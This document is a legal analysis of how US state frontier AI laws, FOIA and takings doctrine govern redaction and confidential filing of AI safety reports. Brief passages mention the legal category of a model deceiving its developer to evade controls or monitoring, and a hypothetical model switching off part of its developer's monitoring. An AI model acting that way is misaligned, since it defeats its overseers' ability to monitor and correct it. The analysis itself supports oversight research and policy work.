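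The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may forbid notes or copies.

The developer can then redact the audit report before publishing it and sending it to the state. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact the copy it shows them too.

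Another part of the Act exempts "any unredacted version" of the audit report held by these officials, along with the auditor's notes, from public-records requests. The exemption does not entitle officials to demand the full report, but legislators seem to have expected that they would sometimes obtain it, perhaps from a developer who volunteered it or through an investigation.

If the auditor concludes that a developer improperly hid a failed safety test, the report must describe this as a material deviation from the law. The developer would struggle to redact that conclusion because it is not a trade secret. But it might be able to redact the details of the test, and officials would have to decide whether to investigate without them.

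### Who else can check a redaction

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, went further. It required each large developer to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the framework, and to publish it with redactions. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a fuller copy, in which the developer could redact only what federal law required, so it could not have withheld a passage merely because it contained a trade secret.

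The 2026 amendments repealed that text before it took effect. The replacement is modelled closely on California's law and omits the right of access. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and, like the public, will see redacted versions of frameworks and transparency reports.

The office may be able to restore some access through its rulemaking power. Section 1429 allows it to consider new reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", but does not specify whether that means the full text. Requiring developers to send the public version would achieve little, since officials can already download it. The right to redact applies when a developer publishes a document, so it would not obviously stop the office from requiring a full copy in confidence.

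A developer would reply that the legislature had just repealed a very similar right of access, and that an agency should not restore it on its own authority. Full frameworks would also create a new confidentiality problem, because the RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from the state's public-records law but does not mention frameworks. The office would have to rely on the public-records law's general exemptions.

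The attorneys general have stronger powers, but they need a reason to use them. Under general state law, California's attorney general can subpoena business records while investigating a possible violation, and New York's can do so when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. The Illinois AI law doesn't authorize investigative subpoenas, so the Illinois attorney general would need to use another statute or file a lawsuit. In a lawsuit, any of the three could seek the unredacted document as evidence, usually under a court order that keeps it confidential.

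Before that point, an attorney general has little evidence that a developer has removed too much, because the developer also writes the description of what it removed. Employees may be the best source of information. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. A safety researcher who saw the company delete a bad result would probably qualify. A lawyer or press officer who prepared the published version might have to rely on the states' more general whistleblower laws. A report would be most useful within five years, because the developer may be free to destroy the original text after that.

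An unjustified redaction could lead to a penalty, because a large developer must publish a "compliant document". California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones may also redact. Private parties cannot sue under the New York and Illinois laws, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

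### Why legislatures allow redactions

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. Trade secrets count as property for this purpose, and publication destroys them. A state that forced a developer to publish a trade secret would risk a claim that it had taken the developer's property. Legislatures avoid most of that risk by letting developers remove trade secrets before publication.

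Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains the two tests courts apply to takings claims. A rule that eliminates all of a property's economic value can be a taking automatically. Otherwise, courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), under which they consider how much value the owner lost, whether the government upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. Judges have seldom applied either test to trade secrets, so the outcome of an AI case would be hard to predict.

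*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case, shows how much can depend on what the government promised. Monsanto objected when Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency use the company's health, safety and environmental data to assess competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court reached different conclusions depending on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

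- **Before 22 October 1972**, the pesticide law made no promise of secrecy. A separate law made it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets without authority, but the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* that this was not a guarantee to the companies. There was no taking.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, the law did promise confidentiality for trade secrets. If the agency used or disclosed this data, that could be a taking.
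- **After that date**, Monsanto knew how the agency might use and disclose its data. It chose to submit the data anyway in return for permission to sell its pesticides, so there was no taking.

The Court still refused to stop the agency from using data from the middle period. Monsanto had to use the arbitration system Congress had set up before it could claim compensation for any remaining loss.

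*Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002) suggests that a state cannot publish whatever it likes just because it warns companies in advance, although the decision discussed above might suggest that it can. According to Torruella's opinion, Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of every brand sold in the state, in order of amount. The state could publish the lists if it thought this might reduce risks to public health. The companies argued that competitors could use the lists to copy their products.

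The First Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, held that the law was an unconstitutional taking. According to Musser, the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought publication would destroy the companies' property entirely. The other thought the rule that treats such a loss as automatically a taking applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court also considered the health benefits speculative and the loss enormous. Massachusetts had offered the companies no substantial benefit in exchange for their secrets, so it could not demand them as a condition of selling a legal product.

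Frontier developers look more like the tobacco companies than like Monsanto. New York and Illinois require large developers to register, but none of the three states approves individual models, and a court might not regard permission to stay in business as a special benefit. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins. It distinguished selling ordinary produce from selling dangerous pesticides, and held that the government could not treat permission to sell produce as a special benefit to be exchanged for property.

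These cases help explain why developers may redact what they publish, but not why state officials should be unable to read the full text. A trade secret remains protected when a developer shows it to officials who must keep it confidential, and the first version of the RAISE Act would have given officials access without requiring publication. Takings law probably did not require New York to give up that access.

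A legislature that wanted more public disclosure could also use the *Monsanto* decision as a guide. Musser suggests that the legislature avoid promising secrecy in return for a licence or another benefit, and set up arbitration to compensate companies for secrets they lose. Some scholars think that refusing to promise secrecy defeats any takings claim, while others think a state cannot make companies surrender their property to obtain a licence. States could also argue that takings law gives them more freedom to act in emergencies or to protect public health.

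### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California is now defending AB 2013, a disclosure law that has no redaction clause for trade secrets. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and how the developer cleaned it.

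Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a brief disclosure that it claimed revealed no trade secrets. In its request for an injunction, xAI argued that the law was a taking under both tests. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026.

The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the problem was that xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general and had not claimed that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. A developer defending a redaction could have the same problem if its only explanation was that the passage was "proprietary".

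xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The parties and their supporters were still filing briefs in July 2026, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief in favour of disclosure.

The same court had already rejected a takings claim against an Oregon drug-pricing law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The law requires drug companies to explain certain price increases, and the state can publish even trade secrets if it decides that the public interest requires it. The court held that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the industry's challenge to the law as a whole. Judge Bea agreed that the takings claim failed because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably have expected absolute protection. However, he thought the pricing law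 violated the companies' freedom of speech.

The drug companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and xAI filed a brief in March 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). On 22 June the Court asked for the federal government's opinion. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70–75% of the cases in which it asks for that opinion. Morgan opposes the Oregon law and compares its effect to corporate espionage. If the Court ruled for the drug companies on takings, AB 2013 would be harder to defend. SB 53 would be safer because it lets developers redact their trade secrets. A takings dispute under SB 53 might arise only if the attorney general challenged a redaction and the developer insisted that publishing the passage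 would destroy a trade secret.

The right to redact protects these laws less from First Amendment challenges than from takings claims. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and a developer that removes its secrets from a transparency report must still publish a report on catastrophic risk. Judge Bernal thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on its First Amendment claim, but that was not enough for an injunction. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes free speech challenges as a greater threat than takings claims to the frontier laws in all three states.

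Whether the laws survive a First Amendment challenge depends largely on how strictly judges review them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) argues that states have a better chance of defending laws that require facts about a product than laws that require opinions on contested subjects. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, and a court could treat assessments of catastrophic risk similarly. Frameworks may be easier to defend because they mostly describe the developer's own policies. The Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state could require social media companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

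Requirements to file confidentially may be even safer from legal challenge. Judge Bernal applied the Ninth Circuit's distinction between laws that make a company speak directly to the public and laws that make it report to the government. The Ninth Circuit reserves its strictest review mainly for laws that compel speech to the public.

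## Confidential filings with state agencies

California, New York and Illinois will officially learn about unreleased models mainly through two confidential filings, the internal-use risk summary and the critical safety incident report. The public normally cannot obtain either. The three states' laws use similar language for these filings, but small differences affect who can read them and who they can be passed on to.

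### How California's assessments became confidential

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill dated 16 July, describes an earlier version that required large developers to post "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" on their websites, subject to the usual redaction rules. The committee favoured publication because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, when a model has no transparency report. It wanted experts and the public, as well as officials, to be able to prepare.

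Business groups objected to the bill's disclosure duties in general. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted developers to be able to redact any confidential or proprietary information. They also compared publishing details of a company's cybersecurity to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online.

By September the duty to publish had been removed. Developers would instead send a summary to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which would keep it confidential. In a second analysis with the same title, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not link it to a particular opponent.

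The law itself gives a different reason, public safety. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access to government records. In SB 53, the Legislature found that the filings may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The finding does not mention trade secrets. Safety is a real concern, since an account of how a model evades monitoring could help someone misuse it. However, the July version already let developers redact dangerous passages, so safety does not fully explain why the rest should be kept from the public.

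The change also reduced what the state receives, from the assessments themselves in the July version to only summaries in the final law. As with a transparency report, a developer can leave information out of a summary without indicating that anything is missing.

The final law also narrowed incident reporting. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of model weights. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report the theft of an unreleased model. It also omits the committee's proposal that developers report when a model first reaches one of their own danger thresholds. New York and Illinois adopted the narrower definition of an incident and the confidential summaries.

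### Submitting the filings

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from Cal OES's Cybersecurity Integration Center, describes the secure online portal through which Cal OES takes both filings. Members of the public can use the same portal to report incidents. SB 53 expressly requires a confidential channel only for the summaries, but Cal OES describes all submissions through the portal as confidential.

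None of the three laws specifies what a summary must contain. A California developer can replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling Cal OES in writing, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to the change.

An incident report is short and consists mainly of the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This could happen entirely inside a company without hurting anyone, and a plain description of it could reveal a good deal about an unreleased model.

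Officials in all three states must review developers' incident reports, but the laws do not require anyone to review the summaries. The laws also do not expressly let the agency demand the assessment behind a summary. A summary that omits the worst finding could therefore go unread, and an official who did read it might have no easy way to discover the omission.

New York is still building its system. In September, the state announced the first full-time hire for its AI oversight office, DIGIT (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened an online portal on 10 November so that large developers could register before the RAISE Act takes effect (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). DIGIT will also oversee incident reporting. A week after the portal opened, the state's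 attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency must set up both channels in consultation with the attorney general. Developers must send incident reports to both offices, so at least two sets of officials will have to protect each report. The Illinois Act sets no separate start date for either filing, which suggests that both duties begin when the Act takes effect.

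California has more experience but is still making basic choices. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list sorting incident information by urgency among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also argue that California needs to ensure developers report enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at Cal OES.

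### Who may read a filing

The three laws diverge most clearly in how they tell officials to guard and share what they receive.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions for reports related to internal use | "all necessary precautions" | "all reasonable precautions" | "all necessary precautions" |
| Staff who may see them | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" | Those with a "specific need to know" |
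| Who else may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Who else may receive internal-use summaries | Not stated | "other governmental entities" | Not stated |
| Trade-secret risks when sharing reports | Officials "shall strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them | Officials "shall strongly consider" them |
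| First annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

California's test for access is whether an official's job creates a need to know, so someone who sorts incident reports does not automatically qualify to see a summary about a different company's model. New York's test is nearly circular, because the office decides whom to authorise and could authorise its whole staff. The difference may not matter while the office has only a handful of employees, since most of them could show a need to know.

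"Necessary" is also stricter than "reasonable". Suppose a hacker steals a summary from a server that the agency protected with standard security software but left connected to the internet. New York's office could argue that it acted sensibly, while California's would have to explain why keeping the file offline was not necessary. But none of the three laws sets a penalty for a failure or gives the developer a claim for damages, so the stricter wording may do more to guide officials than to compensate a company after a breach.

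California's wording did not reassure the trade groups opposing SB 53, which argued in September 2025 that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries, and that quarterly filing was unnecessary.

These access rules apply only to reports "related to internal use". That phrase covers every internal-use summary and, on a natural reading, an incident report about a model used internally. It does not cover an incident report about a model the public already uses, even if the report describes a weakness that an unreleased successor shares. Unlike Article 78 in Europe, the laws do not require agencies to delete filings they no longer need.

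### Passing a filing to other public bodies

California and Illinois name the bodies that may receive incident reports. California's list also applies to reports from employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Neither state's list applies to internal-use summaries, and courts often treat such omissions as deliberate. The omission and the need-to-know rule together suggest that Cal OES should not share the summaries with other bodies.

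That reading causes a problem for enforcement. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing or inadequate summary, but the law does not expressly let Cal OES share summaries with the attorney general. The attorney general's staff could argue that they have a specific need to know, or could demand a copy from the developer during an investigation. Illinois avoids much of this problem because its access rule covers the attorney general as well as the agency. New York's law directs its office to consider sending summaries to the attorney general.

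Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists who never see a company's summary cannot compare it with what insiders tell them.

New York's office has the most freedom to share. It may send both kinds of filing to other "governmental entities", which the law neither defines nor limits to New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. New York might share more than it receives, because neither California nor Illinois lists other states among the bodies that may receive its reports.

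California officials must "strongly consider" trade-secret risks, but they can still share a report. An official who decides that a federal agency needs the report can send it in full, even at the risk of exposing a training method. A developer might be able to challenge an official who never considered the risk, but its case would be much weaker in New York, where considering trade secrets is optional. None of the laws requires officials to warn the developer first or to make the recipient promise confidentiality.

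Once a report leaves the agency, its protection depends largely on where it has gone. A state legislature is covered by different rules in each state:

- **California** exempts the filings from its Public Records Act, which does not apply to the legislature. A separate law governs legislative records, and a developer would have to rely on the exemptions in that law.
- **New York** provides that "any report" the office passes to another governmental entity remains exempt from the state's public-records law, which has a section on the legislature's own records. The protection should therefore follow an incident report there.
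- **Illinois** exempts the report itself, whoever holds it, and its Freedom of Information Act applies to legislative bodies. The exemption should still work.

New York's wording leaves unclear whether internal-use summaries are protected when the office transmits them. The provision refers separately to incident "reports" and internal-use "summaries", but then protects "any report" that the office transmits. A court would probably read this to include summaries, since legislators had no obvious reason to leave the more sensitive document unprotected, but a requester could argue otherwise.

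Once a federal agency has a report, federal law governs it, and state exemptions do not bind the agency. The federal Freedom of Information Act has its own protection for trade secrets, and federal employees can face criminal charges for disclosing them without authority. If the report reaches Congress, members can reveal its contents in official proceedings without being sued or prosecuted. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this immunity covered a senator who had read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting.

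Under California's records law, a state agency that shares an exempt record with another government agency can still refuse later public requests for its own copy, as long as the other agency agrees to keep the record confidential. Cal OES therefore has a reason to get that agreement in writing, even though SB 53 does not require it.

All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, even if that rule does not require a report to the state. A developer might then report only to the federal government, and only federal law would protect the filing. New York is the exception because it requires the developer to send its office a copy at the same time.

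### The edges of the records exemptions

All three laws expressly exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from the state's public-records law. An official who receives a request for one does not have to work out which sentences contain trade secrets, because the exemption covers the whole document. It also covers harmless or embarrassing passages that a developer could not have redacted from a public report.

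New York's exemption for summaries appears to contain a drafting error. In S. 8828, the New York State Senate exempted reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but that section deals with frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to file summaries is in section 1422, and it remains there in the codified text as revised in April (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). The drafters probably adapted California's law, which puts the duties to publish and to file summaries in one section, and forgot to update the reference when they put those duties in separate sections.

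If the reference stands, a journalist could request a summary and argue that no specific exemption covers it, because developers do not file summaries under section 1421. New York courts read exemptions from the public-records law narrowly, which would help the journalist. The office would have two good replies. First, section 1421 requires a developer's framework to cover assessing risk from internal use, so the reference could describe the source of the assessments rather than the source of the duty to file them. Second, the journalist's reading would leave this part of the exemption with almost nothing to protect, a result courts try to avoid.

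The office would probably win, but a cautious developer could still request trade-secret treatment under the general records law when it files. If the specific exemption failed, that request would protect a training method but not a finding that was merely embarrassing.

The Illinois General Assembly cited the right subsection for summaries but made a similar error in the exemption for employees' reports, which refers to section 30 of the Act although the whistleblower rules are in section 20. These reports matter to developers because an employee who reports a danger may also describe the technology that causes it.

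If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The exemptions protect incident reports submitted to the state offices that run the system, but they do not clearly cover a warning to a city police department. The city might have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for investigation files. The warning could reveal more than the incident report, because a company trying to prevent deaths has little time to remove sensitive details.

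It is also unclear whether the exemption covers what officials write themselves. A Cal OES analyst might copy two paragraphs from a summary into a memo or an email to a colleague, but the exemption refers to the "report", not to documents based on it. Cal OES could still withhold the copied paragraphs under its general exemptions, but it would have to justify doing so. Illinois legislators expressly exempted an outside auditor's notes and "derivative documents", but not notes on summaries or incidents.

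A public-records exemption usually lets an agency refuse a request for a document but doesn't forbid the agency to release it voluntarily. Limits on access prevent voluntary release of internal-use filings. To stop an official from publishing an incident report about a released model, a developer would have to rely on other laws, including trade-secret law.

### Anonymised annual reports

The public will learn about these filings mainly through annual reports. From January 2027, Cal OES must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The reports must use only "anonymized and aggregated" information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or safety. The July committee analysis argued that without such reports, people who could respond to a danger might never hear of it.

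Removing the company's name gives little protection when only a few companies file. Suppose five developers file with Cal OES, and the annual report describes one incident in which a model used internally switched off part of its developer's monitoring. A reader who guesses at random has a one-in-five chance of naming the right company. If the report adds that the model was designing computer chips, and only two of the five do that work, the chance rises to one in two. If the reader also knows that one of the two does three times as much chip design as the other, and the risk of an incident is proportional to the amount of work, then guessing that company will be right three times in four.

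Competitors are even more likely to identify the developer, because each knows whether the incident was its own. Each of the other four developers starts with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and if one of them is the only other company that designs chips, it can identify the developer with certainty. Anonymity therefore protects least against rivals, who have the most to gain from a trade secret.

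The problem is worse if several states describe the same incident, because readers can compare the reports. If California's report contains a detail that fits only companies A and B, and New York's contains one that fits only A and C, readers can infer that the company is A. Illinois must also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which gives readers most of the likely candidates. The list omits smaller frontier developers, which must report incidents too.

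Aggregation does not help much with such small numbers, since a total based on one incident describes that incident. Statistical agencies often withhold figures that come from fewer than three companies. If Cal OES followed that practice, it might have almost nothing to publish. It could instead report only broad categories, such as "one incident involving deception of the developer", but then safety researchers would not learn what went wrong or how to prevent it.

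The company's anonymity in the annual report matters most when a model deceives its developer and nobody outside the company notices, since the report may be the first public sign of the incident. It matters less when an incident kills people, because the company's name will probably be in the news already.

California's report need not cover internal-use summaries, so the public may not learn how many Cal OES received. New York and Illinois give their agencies more discretion. The agencies may report any information they consider relevant to frontier model safety, and they must anonymise and aggregate only the information about incidents. New York's office could therefore tell the public that several developers had found a growing risk from their internal models, as long as it did not reveal a trade secret or endanger anyone.

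## Records requests and the courts: who decides what stays secret

California, New York and Illinois exempt whole categories of AI filings from their public-records laws, so state officials can usually refuse a request without reviewing the document line by line. Federal agencies and the European Commission generally must decide which parts of a file they can release. The developer can object, and a judge can overrule the officials.

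### How a federal agency handles a request

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Requesters do not have to explain why they want a record, so a rival company has the same rights as a journalist. The law professor Margaret Kwoka found that commercial requesters sent about three-quarters of the requests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received in 2013.

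If a developer lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test an unannounced model, a rival can request everything CAISI holds on that model under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The agency has 20 working days to respond, although agencies often take far longer. It must release whatever falls outside FOIA's nine exemptions. If only part of a page is exempt, it must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

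Even an ordinary refusal of a records request could reveal that an unreleased model exists. Agencies can sometimes avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that they have any records. The FDA has a similar rule for new drugs, and generally does not acknowledge an unapproved application unless its existence is already public.

Exemption 4 of FOIA matters most to developers. It covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, defines a trade secret more narrowly under FOIA than general trade-secret law does. The secret must be a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product, and must result from innovation or substantial effort. A training method fits that definition, but a launch date would have to qualify as confidential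 commercial information to be covered.

### What "confidential" means after Argus Leader

For 45 years, courts usually applied the test from *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), under which an agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. The department lost at trial and did not appeal, so a grocery trade group appealed and won. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did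 not decide whether the assurance is required. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

To meet this test, a developer mainly needs to show that it keeps such information private, and ideally that the agency promised to do the same. It does not have to show that a rival could use the information. It would fail the test for a figure it had already published in a system card, or for a training technique its researchers had presented at a conference.

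Exemption 4 also does not let a judge release confidential information because the public badly needs it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the passenger group Flyers Rights requested documents on the changes that persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the aircraft fly again. The group pointed out that the FAA and Boeing had publicly promised transparency, but in 2023 the appeals court in Washington let the FAA withhold Boeing's technical material. A safety group seeking a frontier developer's test methods would face the same obstacle.

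A 2016 amendment to FOIA gives requesters a better argument. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not apply this rule in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had filed its request in 2011.

Trial judges disagree about how much the amendment adds. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2019), a judge in Washington required the agency to explain how disclosure would harm the submitting company's economic or business interests, which is close to what the three justices had wanted. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a California judge held that Exemption 4 protects the privacy of the information itself, so disclosure is enough to cause the harm. The difference could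 decide a request for an account of how a developer trained a model it has since replaced. Under the first approach, the agency would have to explain why such an old account still mattered commercially.

### Criminal penalties and suits to block release

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and much other confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders must lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the appeals court in Washington held that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. The Act therefore removes most of an agency's usual freedom to release exempt records when they contain company secrets. It also lets the government argue that the 2016 amendment's requirement to foresee harm does not apply, because another law prohibits disclosure.

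Prosecutions are rare, but the Act gives officials a reason to be cautious, because they could in theory go to prison for releasing too much. If they withhold too much, the agency risks a lawsuit and may have to pay the requester's legal fees.

Executive Order 12600, issued in 1987, tells agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and to give it time to object. If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why and state when it plans to release the record. Neither Article 78 nor the state laws guarantee this advance notice.

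The company can then file what is called a reverse-FOIA suit to stop the release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself but can ask a court to set aside a release that would violate the Act. The judge normally reviews the agency's reasoning using only the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, so a developer that sends the agency a one-line objection and saves its technical evidence for court may be unable to use that evidence.

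Requesters are in a stronger position when they sue. The judge decides afresh whether the records can be withheld and can read the disputed pages in private. The agency must justify each withholding, usually with a *Vaughn* index, a list that describes each withheld record and explains why it was withheld.

### Results that the government produces itself

Exemption 4 covers information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government, so it does not clearly cover the questions and scores that CAISI produces in its own tests.

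The Flyers Rights decision partly closes this gap. The court let the FAA withhold its own comments where they would have revealed confidential information from Boeing. CAISI could similarly argue that a score reveals what an unreleased model can do, which only the developer knew. A general conclusion, such as a finding that the safeguards were inadequate, would be harder to withhold because it reveals much less about how the model works. A staff memo recommending further tests might fall under Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation.

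The test questions are less protected. Agencies once used Exemption 2 to withhold internal material that could help people evade the rules, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). If the questions concern national security, the government can classify them and withhold them under Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information.

### The White House's unpublished framework

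The 2026 dispute over a White House framework for testing frontier models involves nearly all of these rules. It began with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework for government access to those models.

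Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners". These organisations, which the developer and the government choose together, get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence, but companies had reason to doubt that they were free to refuse. Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

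Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to see the details. A White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

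On 4 August, officials went through the framework at the White House with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Much of what the public knows about the text comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either of those terms. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version.

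Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, filed requests with four agencies on 7 August. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's full text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies taking part or considered for it. The request sought the same information about companies and legal authority, plus the terms of participation, for GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

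Protect Democracy asked the agencies to hurry because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. FOIA allows faster processing if a requester whose main work is informing the public can show urgency. According to the group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), three weeks later no agency had produced a record or agreed to speed up. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance, replying that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) made clear that it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

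The first release, 132 pages from the White House science office, came within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted. The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed to narrow the requests to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies and withheld everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. Such an agreement usually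 commits the government to search for records and decide what it can release, so the refusal may not have broken it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index that came with the letter lists 30 records and 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed | Whose information it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | The government's |
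| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 | The government's |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners, June to September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | A mixture of government decisions and companies' customer lists |

The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

### Are these the companies' secrets or the government's?

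The framework itself, which sets out rules that officials wrote, is unpublished. The government withheld it on the grounds of national security, a law protecting cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of its own deliberations. It did not claim Exemption 4, which covers company secrets, for that document.

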